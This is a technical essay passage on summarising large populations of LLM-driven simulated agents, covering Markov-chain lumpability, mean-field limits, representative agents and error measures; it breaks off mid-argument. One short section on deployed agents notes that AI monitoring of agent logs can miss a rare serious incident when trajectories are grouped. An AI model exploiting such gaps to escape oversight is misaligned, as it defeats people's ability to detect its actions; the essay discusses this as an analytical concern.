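# Grouping AI agents by behaviour: what a summary of many agents keeps and what it loses

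## Why large populations of AI agents are summarised, and what a summary must keep

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow rules and interact, so that researchers can see what the whole population does. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. For decades programmers wrote the agents' rules by hand. Since 2023 many researchers have used large language models instead. The program describes a situation to the language model in words, and the model's answer becomes the agent's action.

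Each answer requires one call to the language model (an LLM call). If N agents each decide once at each of T steps, the simulation needs N × T calls, so ten million agents over eight steps need 80 million. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, ran a simulation of that size, in which agents chose among five responses to news of a hypothetical subway attack, and it took 9.56 days. They also used a faster method that calls the model only for selected agents and reuses their answers for similar ones. This took 209,900 calls and 26.64 hours.

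Simulation costs vary widely. The full simulation of 100,000 agents by Zheng and colleagues needed 800,000 calls, 14.7 hours and about $60 on a cheap model. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, puts a single run of only 1,000 agents at up to tens of dollars and tens of hours. The difference probably comes from the choice of model and how much text each agent reads and writes per step. One run is rarely enough, because comparing two policies or measuring how much the outcome varies by chance means paying for each additional run.

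Existing platforms reduce the number of LLM calls in various ways. OASIS, a social media simulator, supports up to a million agents, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that not every action there involves an LLM call and that not all agents are active all the time. The reduction can be small. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports about 275,000 calls for 15 steps with 19,235 agents, even after batching similar agents together, compared with 288,525 for one call per agent per step.

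The remedy considered here is to sort the agents into groups that behave alike and call the model once or a few times per group. There is some reason to expect this to work. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) describes a run of 50 agents in which the model updated each agent separately, yet about 80% of them still fell into nine groups whose members had similar opinion trajectories. Most of the calls therefore produced nearly the same answer as calls for other agents in the same group.

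But the saving depends entirely on such similarity, as Zheng and colleagues argue. Suppose agents choose between two options and the model answers for only a small fraction of them. Two populations could agree on every agent in that fraction and give opposite answers everywhere else. Those calls can't distinguish the two populations, so any method that uses only them must be badly wrong about at least one. Any method that makes fewer calls therefore relies on an assumption about the agents it skipped, or on a random check of them.

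### The parts of an agent-based model

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, set out the parts in a form that fits most such models. Each agent i has a state sᵢ(t) at time t. In an epidemic model the state might hold the agent's age, sex and infection status. An interaction network fixes who the agent's neighbours are, and each neighbour passes it a message, such as an infection. The agent also has an environment e(t), and the model has fixed parameters θ, for instance how infectious the virus is. An update rule f turns all of this into the agent's next state:

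sᵢ(t+1) = f( sᵢ(t), messages from i's neighbours, e(t), θ )

The program applies f to every agent, updates the environment and repeats. This produces an enormous table of states. Researchers usually want a population-level quantity from it, which is a number or distribution that describes all agents together, such as the daily count of infections.

A language model enters as one more input to f. In the simulation of New York during COVID-19 by Chopra and colleagues, the prompt gives an agent's gender, age, region and income, the number of new cases nearby, the length of the pandemic so far and any stimulus payment. It then asks whether the agent isolates at home, yes or no. The simulation treats the answer as the toss of a coin whose unknown bias depends on the prompt. Ordinary code still handles the rest, including whether a contact passes on the virus. (With 8.4 million agents, they queried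 the model per combination of attributes and not per agent, an approach they call LLM archetypes.)

A procedure therefore replaces the hand-written rule. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) describe its steps in *ODD+LLM*. The program assembles a prompt from a persona, some history, a description of the environment and an instruction about the form of the answer. The model samples a reply, and a parser either extracts a choice from it or rejects it and tries again. The program then maps the choice to an action. They reviewed 28 published simulations and found none that fully specified its main LLM call.

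Details such as the wording of a prompt can change how a group of agents behaves. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly pick one of two letters and score when they match a partner. When the prompt cast the model as an outside observer, as in the original study, 35% of runs settled on the letter M, compared with all 20 runs when the prompt cast it as a player. The rebuild used a different model from the original, so these figures apply only to the rebuild. Still, this means that two agents "behave alike" only under a particular model, prompt and parser, and a grouping that works under one prompt may fail under another.

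### Coarse-graining and the central test

Coarse-graining means replacing the full list of agents' states with fewer variables, such as group totals. Φ denotes one step of the full simulation, and P denotes the operation that computes the summary from the full list. A simulation that uses only the summary needs its own step, Φ̂ (read "phi-hat"). *Graph Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Coarse-Grained Socioeconomic Dynamics* (2024) points out that rules that fit one agent are not valid for an average over many, so the modeller has to write new ones.

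The test of Φ̂ is whether the order of the two operations matters. Stepping forward and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then stepping forward:

PΦ = Φ̂P

The equality PΦ = Φ̂P means that updating every agent and then counting them gives the same result as counting them first and then updating only the counts. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) uses this equality, in different notation, to define when a summary has dynamics of its own, and Itkin applies it to societies of LLM agents. The gap between the two sides, ‖PΦ − Φ̂P‖, is the aggregation error, which Itkin calls the commutation defect.

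A small case shows how a summary can fail the test. Six agents stand in a ring. An active agent stays active, and an inactive agent becomes active if at least one of its two neighbours is active. The summary is the number of active agents, which is now two. The next total is four if the two active agents are side by side, five if one agent stands between them, and six if they are opposite each other. A Φ̂ that receives only the number two returns the same answer in all three cases, so it can't always be right. The best single answer is five, which is off by at most one agent.

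The agents could instead perceive the whole ring, so that each inactive agent becomes active with a probability equal to the share of all agents that are active. Their positions would then not matter, and knowing that two agents are active would be enough to work out the probability of every possible next total.

The choice of summary matters as much as the behaviour of the agents. In the first version of the ring, adding the distance between the two active agents to the summary would correct the prediction for that step. Atay and colleagues point out that the same model can pass the test for one summary and fail it for another. They also describe how a failure can appear to someone who sees only the summary. The total may seem random although every agent follows a fixed rule. In the ring, for example, a total of two is sometimes followed by four and sometimes by six. Or earlier totals, as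 well as the current one, may help to predict the next.

The computation needed to run the full model can grow in proportion to the number of agents. *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that when the test holds, one can run the summary alone instead. When the test holds only approximately, the error after one step is not enough to judge the summary. Itkin distinguishes that error from the error that builds up over many steps, and both from the error in the quantity the researcher finally measures.

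### Agreement with the simulation, agreement with the world

The test compares a simulation that uses little compute with one that uses much more. It doesn't test whether the larger simulation is accurate, but readers can easily mistake a close match between the two for evidence that it is.

The first standard is agreement with the full reference simulation, which is the same simulation run with every agent calling the language model at every step. Zheng and colleagues use this standard and state that it measures fidelity to a computation and provides no evidence about human behaviour. If the language model is biased, a perfect grouping method reproduces that bias across ten million agents.

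The second standard is agreement with real people or real events. Larooij and Törnberg call this operational validity, a term from the modelling literature that means a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose. In the studies of LLM-driven simulations that they reviewed, many researchers had relied only on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable. That is weak evidence, because an agent can sound like a voter or a patient without choosing as one would. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) puts this mismatch first in its list of problems.

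*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with human players in a real experiment, who repeatedly chose between cooperating with all their neighbours on a network and defecting. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off among both the agents and the humans. On the lattice network, the agents cooperated in 29% of rounds on average and the humans in 37%. The match was much worse for the spread between individuals, with a standard deviation of 0.069 among the agents and 0.170 among the humans. The averages were close partly because the researchers had tried nine models and kept the one whose average was closest to the human one.

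In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on four tasks of predicting people's attitudes. Giving a model more details about each person generally improved its predictions for individuals, but in some cases made the predicted distribution for the whole population less accurate. Simulating more people reduced random variation but not systematic bias, and the results stabilised at around 50 to 100 people. For a plain survey question, then, a million agents may be no more accurate than a hundred. Larger populations have to be justified by interaction between agents or by the need to study small subgroups.

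Matching individual people is harder still. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites work on "digital twins", in which researchers build each agent from one person's answers. On new material, the twins' responses correlated at only about 0.20 with those of the people they were modelled on, and drifted toward the population average.

A grouping method's errors and the language model's errors can cancel, so a grouped simulation can match real data more closely than the full reference simulation does even when the grouping is inaccurate. And if LLM agents differ from one another less than people do, grouping them will probably look safer than grouping people would be.

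### Measuring agreement

Two measures recur in this literature, one for the population and one for its members. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions, say the shares of agents choosing each option in the grouped simulation (A) and in the full reference (B). Take the average of the two, M = (A + B)/2. Then

JSD(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M)

where KL(A‖M) is the sum, over all options, of A's share times the logarithm of A's share divided by M's share. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2 it reaches 1 when they have no option in common.

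Small divergence values can correspond to large differences. With two options and base 2, shares of 60% and 50% for the first option give a divergence of 0.007. Shares of 60% and 40% give 0.029, and shares of 60% and 25% give 0.093. Zheng and colleagues report a similar value, 0.094, for their shortcut at ten million agents. Their question had five options, so the comparison is only a rough guide to size, but an error of 0.094 is not negligible.

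Exact match is the share of agents whose state in the grouped simulation equals the state of the same agent in the full reference. It can be poor while the divergence is zero. Take five agents who answer yes or no:

| Agent | Full reference simulation | Grouped simulation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no |

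Both columns have three yeses and two noes, so the divergence is 0. But four of the five agents have the wrong answer, so exact match is 0.2.

Real results show a milder version of this. At 10,000 agents, Zheng and colleagues obtained a low divergence of 0.014, but an exact match of 0.662, which leaves about a third of the agents in the wrong state. One measure can also improve while the other worsens. Between one million and ten million agents, divergence worsened from 0.062 to 0.094, while exact match improved from 0.517 to 0.544.

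An exact-match score has to be compared with a baseline. If 60% of agents say yes and a program assigns answers at random in the same proportion, it will match 52% of them on average (0.6² + 0.4²). The highest achievable score may also be below 1, because two runs of the full reference will not fully match if the language model samples its answers. If nearly every agent's state is right, the distribution of those states must be nearly right too, but the distribution can be right even when many individual agents' states are wrong.

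### Simulated agents and deployed agents

In the cases so far, the group's answer has decided what its members do. Grouping is also useful for agents that are already at work writing code or handling requests. These agents leave logs, which *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes as semi-structured records of intermediate decisions, tool interactions and execution states. Someone has to read these logs, usually with the help of another language model, and the amount of reading again grows with N × T. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories in five months and assigned a category and a severity level to each interaction it reviewed.

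In a simulation, a wrong answer for a group goes into the next round of prompts and can change everything that happens afterwards. If no representative, the agent whose answers stand for its group, ever takes some rare action, that action never occurs in the simulation. A deployed agent, by contrast, has already acted, whatever group an analyst later puts it in. Its rare action is in the log, but nobody may read that entry. Low divergence is therefore little reassurance to someone looking for one serious incident among millions of trajectories, because divergence can be low even when the one agent that matters is in the wrong group.

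## Exact aggregation: when group totals follow a law of their own

A grouped simulation can match the full one exactly if the current group totals contain all the information relevant to predicting future totals. Long before language models existed, mathematicians worked out when this happens for Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

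*Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (Banisch, Lima and Araújo, 2012) shows that an agent-based model is usually a Markov chain. Each state of the chain is a configuration, which lists the state of every agent. If each of N agents is either for or against something, there are 2^N configurations, which is 8 for three agents and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. At each step the model picks some agents at random and applies a rule to them, which moves the population from one configuration to another with a definite probability. A table of all these probabilities would describe the model completely, but for a hundred agents it would be too large to write down.

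A summary partitions the configurations, meaning that it places each one in exactly one set. Counting the supporters among a hundred agents, for example, gives 101 sets, one for each possible number of supporters. Recording totals for each group of agents also produces a partition, in which two configurations share a set if every group has the same totals in both.

The chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if the sets form a Markov chain of their own, wherever the model starts. Atay and colleagues restate the condition for this from Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains*. Take two sets A and B, pick a configuration x in A, and add up the probabilities of moving from x to each configuration in B. The sum must be the same for every x in A:

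Σ P(x, y) = Σ P(x′, y), summing over all y in B, for any x and x′ in A

The chain is lumpable with respect to the partition only if this condition holds for every pair of sets, and the common sums are then the transition probabilities of the smaller chain. The condition is the form that the equality PΦ = Φ̂P takes in models that involve chance.

The textbook's example is the weather in the Land of Oz. A sunny day leads to rain or snow, with probability 1/2 each. After rain, the probabilities are 1/4 for sun, 1/2 for more rain and 1/4 for snow. After snow, they are 1/4 for sun, 1/4 for rain and 1/2 for more snow. Rain and snow both lead to sun with probability 1/4, so merging them into "bad weather" loses nothing when predicting whether tomorrow is sunny. One can't merge sun and rain this way, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4.

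### Interchangeable agents

There are 2^N configurations, too many to check the condition directly. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (Banisch and Lima, 2012) instead uses the network of N agents to find valid partitions. It studies the voter model, a standard model of how opinions spread. At each step, the model draws an agent i and a neighbour j with probability ω(i, j), and i adopts j's opinion. On a connected network, all agents eventually agree.

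Suppose we can relabel the agents without changing any of the probabilities ω. Then a move from configuration x to configuration y has the same probability as the move from the relabelled x to the relabelled y. If we put every configuration in a set with all its relabelled versions, both moves end in the same set. The sums in the Kemeny–Snell condition therefore agree, and the partition is lumpable.

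For a group of agents, this means the members must be interchangeable. Swapping any two of them must leave every probability in the model unchanged.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) extends the argument to agents with more than two possible states and to symmetries of the rule. Eight agents with three possible opinions have 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. If all agents are interchangeable, we only need to count how many hold each opinion, which leaves 45 states. If the rule is also the same for every opinion, we can count how many agents hold one opinion and group the rest together, which leaves nine states.

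This second reduction will often be unavailable with language models, because they tend to choose some options more often than others. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated populations in which randomly paired agents score when they choose the same one of two words. Both words are equally good for scoring, yet for each word pair, populations of 24 Llama-based agents settled on the same word in nearly every run.

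Symmetry guarantees lumpability, but a partition can be lumpable without it. If one agent ignores all the others, for instance, that agent's state follows a law of its own however irregular the rest of the network is. Banisch and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that without any symmetry there is no Markovian description above the level of individual agents. Symmetry does give a general method for finding lumpable partitions, though, and finding one without it takes luck.

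### One community and two

On a complete network, where everyone is equally likely to consult anyone, all agents are interchangeable and the total number of supporters k is enough. To gain a supporter, the model must draw an opponent, with probability (N − k)/N, who then consults a supporter, with probability k/N. Losing one requires the reverse. If agents may also draw themselves, the probabilities are

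P(k → k + 1) = P(k → k − 1) = k(N − k)/N²

and k otherwise stays the same. With 100 agents and 50 supporters, each of the two changes has probability 0.25.

Banisch and Lima note that the number of supporters, k, is enough to determine the chances of its own next change only if mixing is uniform. If there are exactly two supporters, they gain a third when an opponent consults one of them, but not when they consult each other. The chance of a gain therefore depends on how often these two consult each other, so k is enough only if this is the same for every pair of agents.

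Now suppose the 100 agents form two communities of 50, with ties inside a community 100 times as strong as ties across. Agents then consult their own community about 99% of the time. If all 50 supporters are in one community, the total rises only when the agent drawn is an opponent (probability 1/2) who consults the other community (probability about 1/100), so the probability of gaining a supporter is about 0.005. If each community has 25 supporters, an opponent consults a supporter about half the time, so the probability is about 0.25. Both populations have 50 supporters, but the second is about fifty times as likely to gain another in the next step.

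The difference persists over thousands of steps, as Banisch and Lima calculated:

| Starting point, with 50 supporters of 100 | Chance of gaining a supporter in the next step | Average steps to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixing | 0.25 | 6,880 |
| Two communities, 25 supporters in each | about 0.25 | 9,437 |
| Two communities, all 50 in one | 0.005 | 11,921 |

After 5,000 steps, about 40% of the runs that start with 25 supporters in each community have reached agreement, compared with 20% of those that start with all 50 in one. A simulation that follows only k represents these two starting points identically.

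Counting supporters separately in each community restores exactness. Let m and l be the two totals, γ the probability of drawing a particular pair within a community, and α the probability of drawing a particular pair across communities. The first community gains a supporter with probability

γ m(50 − m) + α l(50 − m)

which depends only on m and l. The other three possible changes have similar formulas. There are 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations of m and l in place of 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, and a program that simulates a single run needs to store only the two current totals.

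All 100 agents in this example copy whomever they consult. If a researcher tested them one at a time in a range of situations, they would all have the same response profile, so a method that groups agents by response profile would put them all in one group. But predictions based on that group's totals would be wrong. Similar behaviour is therefore not sufficient for grouping agents if their connections differ. For agents that exchange messages, it also matters who reads whose messages.

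Having the same kind of position in the network does not make agents interchangeable either. In a ring where each agent consults its two neighbours, all positions are alike, and rotating the whole ring leaves every agent with the same neighbours. But swapping two agents and leaving the others in place changes who sits next to whom. Grouping configurations that are rotations of each other reduces 32 configurations to 8 sets for five agents. In general, it leaves at least 2^N/N sets, which is more than 10²⁸ for 100 agents.

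Exact grouping is harder on irregular networks. KhudaBukhsh, Auddy and colleagues point out in *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) that large random networks of several common kinds almost always have no symmetry. Social networks are irregular too, so exact grouping is mostly limited to stylised models, such as a few well-mixed communities. In other models, one has to accept some error and ask how large it can become.

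### How much error approximate grouping allows

The simplest relaxation allows the sums in the Kemeny–Snell condition to differ slightly. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) defines a chain as ε-lumpable if no two configurations in the same set differ by more than ε in their probability of moving to any other set. When the single total k summarises the two communities, ε is at least 0.25 (the gap between the two cases above), which is far too large for the total to be useful.

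A small ε limits the error of one step. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) bounds how much each further step can add. A step of a Markov chain never increases the total difference between two probability distributions, so earlier errors don't grow, and the total error is at most the sum of the errors added at each step. If each step adds at most 0.001, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, the error after 100 steps is at most 0.1. After 2,000 steps the bound reaches 2, the largest difference two distributions can have, so it no longer rules anything out. The true error may be much smaller.

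KhudaBukhsh and colleagues relax the symmetry instead. They treat two agents as interchangeable if the network looks the same from both of them out to a chosen number of links. To measure the error, they expand the reduced chain back into a chain over full configurations and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step between the expanded chain and the original. They prove that, for one way of expanding the chain, this divergence never rises as the neighbourhoods get larger. Once the neighbourhoods cover the whole network, the partition is exactly lumpable, although the measured divergence may still be above zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of the divergence for any particular neighbourhood size.

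They tested the method on an epidemic in random networks of only ten agents, which have 1,024 configurations. The error fell steeply as the neighbourhoods grew, but so did the compression, because fewer agents looked alike. The tests therefore don't show that the method would compress a large network much. The guarantee also doesn't cover every way of expanding the reduced chain. With a different expansion, splitting two sets into four raises the measured error from 0.0019 to 0.0309 in an eight-state example from KhudaBukhsh and colleagues.

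Ecologists faced the same problem in replacing many species with a few totals. *Aggregation in model ecosystems. I. Perfect aggregation* (Iwasa, Andreasen and Levin, 1987) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for doing so without error. Its examples support combining variables that are functionally similar or complementary. In a simple case of similarity, two species share one food supply and always grow at the same rate per head, so the growth of their combined population depends only on its size. If their rates differ, it also depends on the proportion of each species, and the total no longer follows a law of its own.

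When perfect aggregation is impossible, one can look for the rule that fits the totals best. Iwasa, Levin and Andreasen (1989), in *Aggregation in model ecosystems II. Approximate aggregation*, found that the best rule depends heavily on the measure of error and on the time horizon. Suppose two equally large populations grow exponentially, one at a rate of 2 per day and the other at 1. The single rate that gives the right total is 1.5 at the very start, 1.62 for a one-day forecast and 1.86 for a five-day forecast, because the faster population makes up more and more of the total. A grouping tuned on short runs may therefore be the wrong one for long runs. Their method finds the best rule for a chosen criterion but sets no general limit on how large that rule's error may be.

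Group totals can also follow a law of their own when the members are not interchangeable. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) studied nearly decomposable systems, whose parts have strong internal links and only weak links to each other. In the short run, the parts behave as if they were independent. In the long run, a system with one variable per part describes the whole.

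*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) states the result for a Markov chain whose states form two blocks, with only small probabilities of moving between them. After a fairly small number of steps, the block the chain started in still matters, but its starting state within that block no longer does. Much later, the starting block stops mattering too. Between these two times, the block alone is a good summary. The states in a block may differ greatly, but the chain moves among them so quickly that the differences average out before it leaves the block.

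If the ties between the two communities are weak enough, each community first reaches agreement internally. The population then spends most of its time with both communities in favour, both against, or one on each side. Banisch and Lima show that the time to full agreement grows without limit as these ties weaken.

*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) expresses the accuracy of this approximation in terms of ε, here the maximum strength of the links between parts, and derives a procedure for estimates in ε². The accuracy also depends on the internal structure of the parts, so links of 1% do not guarantee an error of 1%. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) proves that the error in nearly decomposable chains can equal a general error bound, so weak links alone don't justify a tighter bound. According to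 *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, numerical work suggests that the approximation is robust when the short-run and long-run time scales are far apart. When they are not, the usual formula can be badly misleading.

### Computational closure and agents with private memory

*Software in the natural world* restates lumpability in terms of prediction. A summary has information closure if its own past predicts its future at least as well as the full configuration does. The paper compares such summaries to software, which a programmer can understand without following the electrons in the chip.

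The smallest machine that predicts a process as well as possible merges all past histories that lead to the same forecast. The full model and the summary each have such a machine, and the summary is computationally closed if merging states of the full model's machine gives the summary's machine. If a summary is computed from the current configuration and has information closure, it is also computationally closed, but a computationally closed summary may lack information closure.

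Information closure is safer in practice than computational closure because it corresponds to lumpability from any starting distribution. Computational closure may hold for only some starting distributions, and can fail when an intervention moves the population away from those.

One of the paper's examples models refugees moving between locations. Each refugee decides whether to leave, and where to go, with probabilities that depend on the locations and routes. Under certain conditions, the number of people at each location follows a law of its own, and the amount of computation then depends much more on the number of locations than on the number of people.

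An analyst who has only the totals might test whether the summary is complete by checking whether earlier totals help to predict the next one. Atay and colleagues prove that earlier totals add at most as much information about the next total as the full configuration would. The summary is therefore incomplete if earlier totals help, but it may still be incomplete if they don't.

Agents based on language models are a hard case because they often keep private text between steps, such as notes or a record of past encounters. Two agents in the same visible state may act differently because they remember different things, so counts of visible states are generally not lumpable. As with the two communities, the remedy is to add the missing information to the summary, here by counting how many agents have each possible memory.

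The word game of Flint and colleagues shows that this can work. Each agent remembers its last H encounters, including both players' words, whether they matched and the resulting score. With two words to choose from, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so a full memory has 4^H possible contents, or 1,024 if H is 5. Flint and colleagues obtained the model's word probabilities for every possible memory in advance and ran the game from this stored table. The results agreed closely with runs that called the language model directly.

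All agents in a run use the same model and meet partners at random, so any two are interchangeable. The number of agents with each memory therefore satisfies the Kemeny–Snell condition exactly, given the stored probabilities. The number of LLM calls depends on H, not on the number of agents, so a population of ten thousand needs no more calls than one of 24.

But the table grows quickly. At H = 10 a full memory has over a million possible contents, and a memory written in free text has far more. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) tested agents with a private working memory that was typically under 100 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber any population of agents, so nearly every agent would have a different memory. Counting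 agents per memory would still be exact, but it would save almost no calls, because each distinct memory needs its own.

Leaving memory out of the summary is risky. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) varied how much agents remembered in a game where they move around and either cooperate with their neighbours or defect. As memory grew longer, stable clusters of cooperating agents gave way to clusters that formed and collapsed, and then to scattered defection. This shows that memory affects what the population does, though it does not prove that a summary without memory would fail at any one memory length. Itkin argues that if agents have long memories, a law for the totals needs an extra term for the past.

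The remaining option is to group agents whose memories differ in wording but have the same consequences. Two agents whose notes read "my partner cheated me" and "I was cheated by my partner" could probably share a group. The grouping is exact only if the model gives both agents the same probabilities for their next action, now and after any further messages they might both receive. No finite set of test questions can establish this for free text, so grouping such agents is an approximation whose error has to be measured.

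## The average agent and the mean-field approximation

When agents can't be grouped exactly, the most drastic approximation puts them all in one group and keeps only an average. One way to do this is to replace the population with a representative agent, a single individual with average characteristics whose choice stands for the whole population's. The other is the mean-field approximation, which keeps many individuals with their own characteristics but has each respond to the population average instead of to particular other agents.

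Suppose that agents see a warning signal g and act with probability

1/(1 + exp(−10(g − c)))

This S-shaped curve passes 50% when the signal g equals the agent's threshold c. If half the agents have a threshold of 0.4, the other half have a threshold of 1.0, and everyone sees a signal of 0.5, then a representative agent with the average threshold, 0.7, acts with probability 12%. In the actual population, 73% of the low-threshold agents act and fewer than 1% of the others do, so 37% act overall. A mean-field calculation gives the correct 37% because it keeps both thresholds and averages only the signal, which is the same for everyone.

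### Why averaging the signal can fail

If every agent instead has a threshold of 0.7, and half see a signal of 0.2 and half see 0.8, the average signal is still 0.5, so the mean-field prediction is 12%. But 73% of the agents who see 0.8 act and almost none of the others do, so the true share is again 37%. This time the mean-field approximation fails too, because it assumes every agent saw a signal of 0.5, which none of them did. The error is just as large with ten million agents.

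The general rule is Jensen's inequality. The average of a curve's values is at least as large as its value at the average input where the curve bends upwards, and at most as large where it bends downwards. The curve here bends upwards below 0.7 and downwards above it. Signals of 0.4 and 0.6 produce 16%, while their average gives 12%. Signals of 0.8 and 1.0 produce 84%, while their average gives 88%. Signals of 0.5 and 0.9 are symmetric around 0.7, so the two deviations cancel and both figures are 50%.

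When signals differ only slightly, the bias is about half the curve's second derivative times the variance of the signals. At g = 0.5 the second derivative is about 8, so a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a bias of 4 percentage points, which matches the result for signals of 0.4 and 0.6. For signals of 0.2 and 0.8, the formula gives 36 points instead of the true 25, so it is unreliable when agents see very different signals.

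### When a population behaves like one individual

The bias vanishes if the response is a straight line. Economists arrived at this condition by studying consumer demand. Total demand for a good generally depends on how much wealth each person has. In the 1950s and early 1960s, W. M. Gorman asked when it depends only on total wealth.

Take $100 from one person and give it to another. Total wealth hasn't changed, so total demand must not change either, and this requires both people to adjust their demand by the same amount per dollar. The requirement applies to every pair of people and every transfer, so each person's demand must have the form

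xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) wᵢ

where p stands for prices and wᵢ for the person's wealth. The constant aᵢ may differ between people, but the slope b may not. Adding up over everyone gives the sum of the constants plus b times total wealth, and the distribution of wealth drops out. If one person spends 20 cents of each extra dollar on restaurant meals and another spends 50 cents, moving $100 from the first to the second raises demand for meals by $30, and the total is no longer enough.

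Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* reaches a similarly restrictive result for preferences. A representative agent whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only if people's utility is linear in what they receive and whatever distinguishes one person from another, such as risk aversion, enters as a separate added term.

Kirman (1992) argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that a representative individual misleads even when economists can construct one whose choices match the totals. His most important objection for simulation is that a new policy often affects some people and not others, so an individual who matched the totals before the change may not match them afterwards. For example, a rule that limits how much investors may borrow to buy shares constrains only some of them, so a representative investor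 fitted to the old market leads to wrong predictions about the new one. An average agent that reproduces a baseline run is therefore weak evidence about what an intervention would do.

Kirman also drew on theorems from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu. They show that even if every consumer is a textbook maximiser, total demand is guaranteed only to be continuous, to respect the overall budget, and to depend only on relative prices. It may be inconsistent, with the group choosing x when y was available and later choosing y when x was available, which no textbook consumer would do. A population that looks consistent in total may also contain members who are not.

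The representative may even disagree with everyone it represents. Kirman cites a numerical example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers situation a to situation b while every individual prefers b. When a representative-agent model fits the data badly, a researcher can't tell whether the theory of behaviour is wrong or only the assumption that one individual can represent the group.

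Not all of these objections apply to the mean-field approximation, because it keeps individuals who differ. But Kirman wanted economists to study direct interaction between individuals, which the approximation also removes.

### A case where one average nearly suffices

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found in 1998 that a single average can work well in a very unequal population. In their model economy, many consumers face income risks they can't insure against. To decide how much to save, each consumer must forecast wages and interest rates. Those depend on the economy's future capital, and so in principle on the whole distribution of wealth. Krusell and Smith let the consumers forecast from average wealth alone, and the forecasts were almost perfect.

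This is because Gorman's condition nearly holds. Consumers who plan far ahead can absorb most income shocks by saving in good times and drawing on savings in bad ones. The amount they save is almost a straight-line function of their wealth, with nearly the same slope for everyone except the very poor, who own so little of the capital that they hardly affect the total.

This result uses a mean-field approximation rather than a representative agent, since each consumer keeps their own wealth and income. It also depends on the economy being modelled. When Krusell and Smith let consumers differ in their preferences too, total consumption clearly departed from that of a single consumer who spends according to long-run income. One average may likewise summarise unequal language-model agents, but one has to check whether their responses are close to straight lines with a common slope over the range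 where most of the total comes from.

### The mean-field limit

Thomas Kurtz proved that the mean-field approximation becomes exact as the population grows, for Markov chains that count how many members are in each state and whose rates of change depend on the share in each state. *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) summarises the result. Over a fixed period, the shares in a large population closely follow the solution of an ordinary differential equation, with normally distributed fluctuations of order 1/√N, where N is the population size.

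Henry McKean obtained a related limit for particles with continuous states, building on Mark Kac's work on gases. *McKean-Vlasov Differential Equations* (2026) describes how, as N grows, a system of N interacting particles approaches an equation for one particle whose motion depends on the distribution of all of them. This is called propagation of chaos. If the particles start out independent and affect each other only through the whole population, any small number of them stay nearly independent.

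The 1/√N arises because independent deviations partly cancel. If N agents each act with probability p, independently of each other, the number who act has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing that number by N gives the share who act, which has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), so halving the error takes four times as many agents. For p = 12%, the standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points with 100 agents, 0.32 with 10,000 and 0.01 with ten million.

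As the number of agents grows, the error in the share who act shrinks, even though the error in the count grows. With ten million agents, the number who act still varies by about 1,000. *Analysis of Petri Net Models through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2014) makes this point about using Kurtz's limit for finite populations, where the noise that the limit leaves out is small relative to the mean but not in absolute terms.

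The restriction to a fixed period also matters. In the voter model with uniform mixing, gains and losses are equally likely, so the mean-field equation predicts that a 50% share stays at 50% forever. But the population of 100 reached full agreement after 6,880 steps on average, or about 69 per agent. The number of steps per agent grows roughly in proportion to N. The mean-field prediction is therefore accurate over any period chosen in advance if the population is large enough, but it doesn't capture the full agreement that every finite population eventually reaches.

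### Which agents see the same signal

Itkin applies this theory to societies of language-model agents. The method fits a surrogate, a model that needs little compute, to decisions from a few hundred to a few thousand LLM calls. The surrogate then makes the agents' decisions in place of the language model, so a laptop can run the society at any size. Itkin's central claim is that what each agent perceives largely determines whether a single average is enough, and that researchers can work this out before running anything.

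Let g\* be the true signal and A(g) the population's average response if every agent perceived g. The simplest surrogate predicts A(g\*). Its error depends on how the signals that agents perceive differ from g\*.

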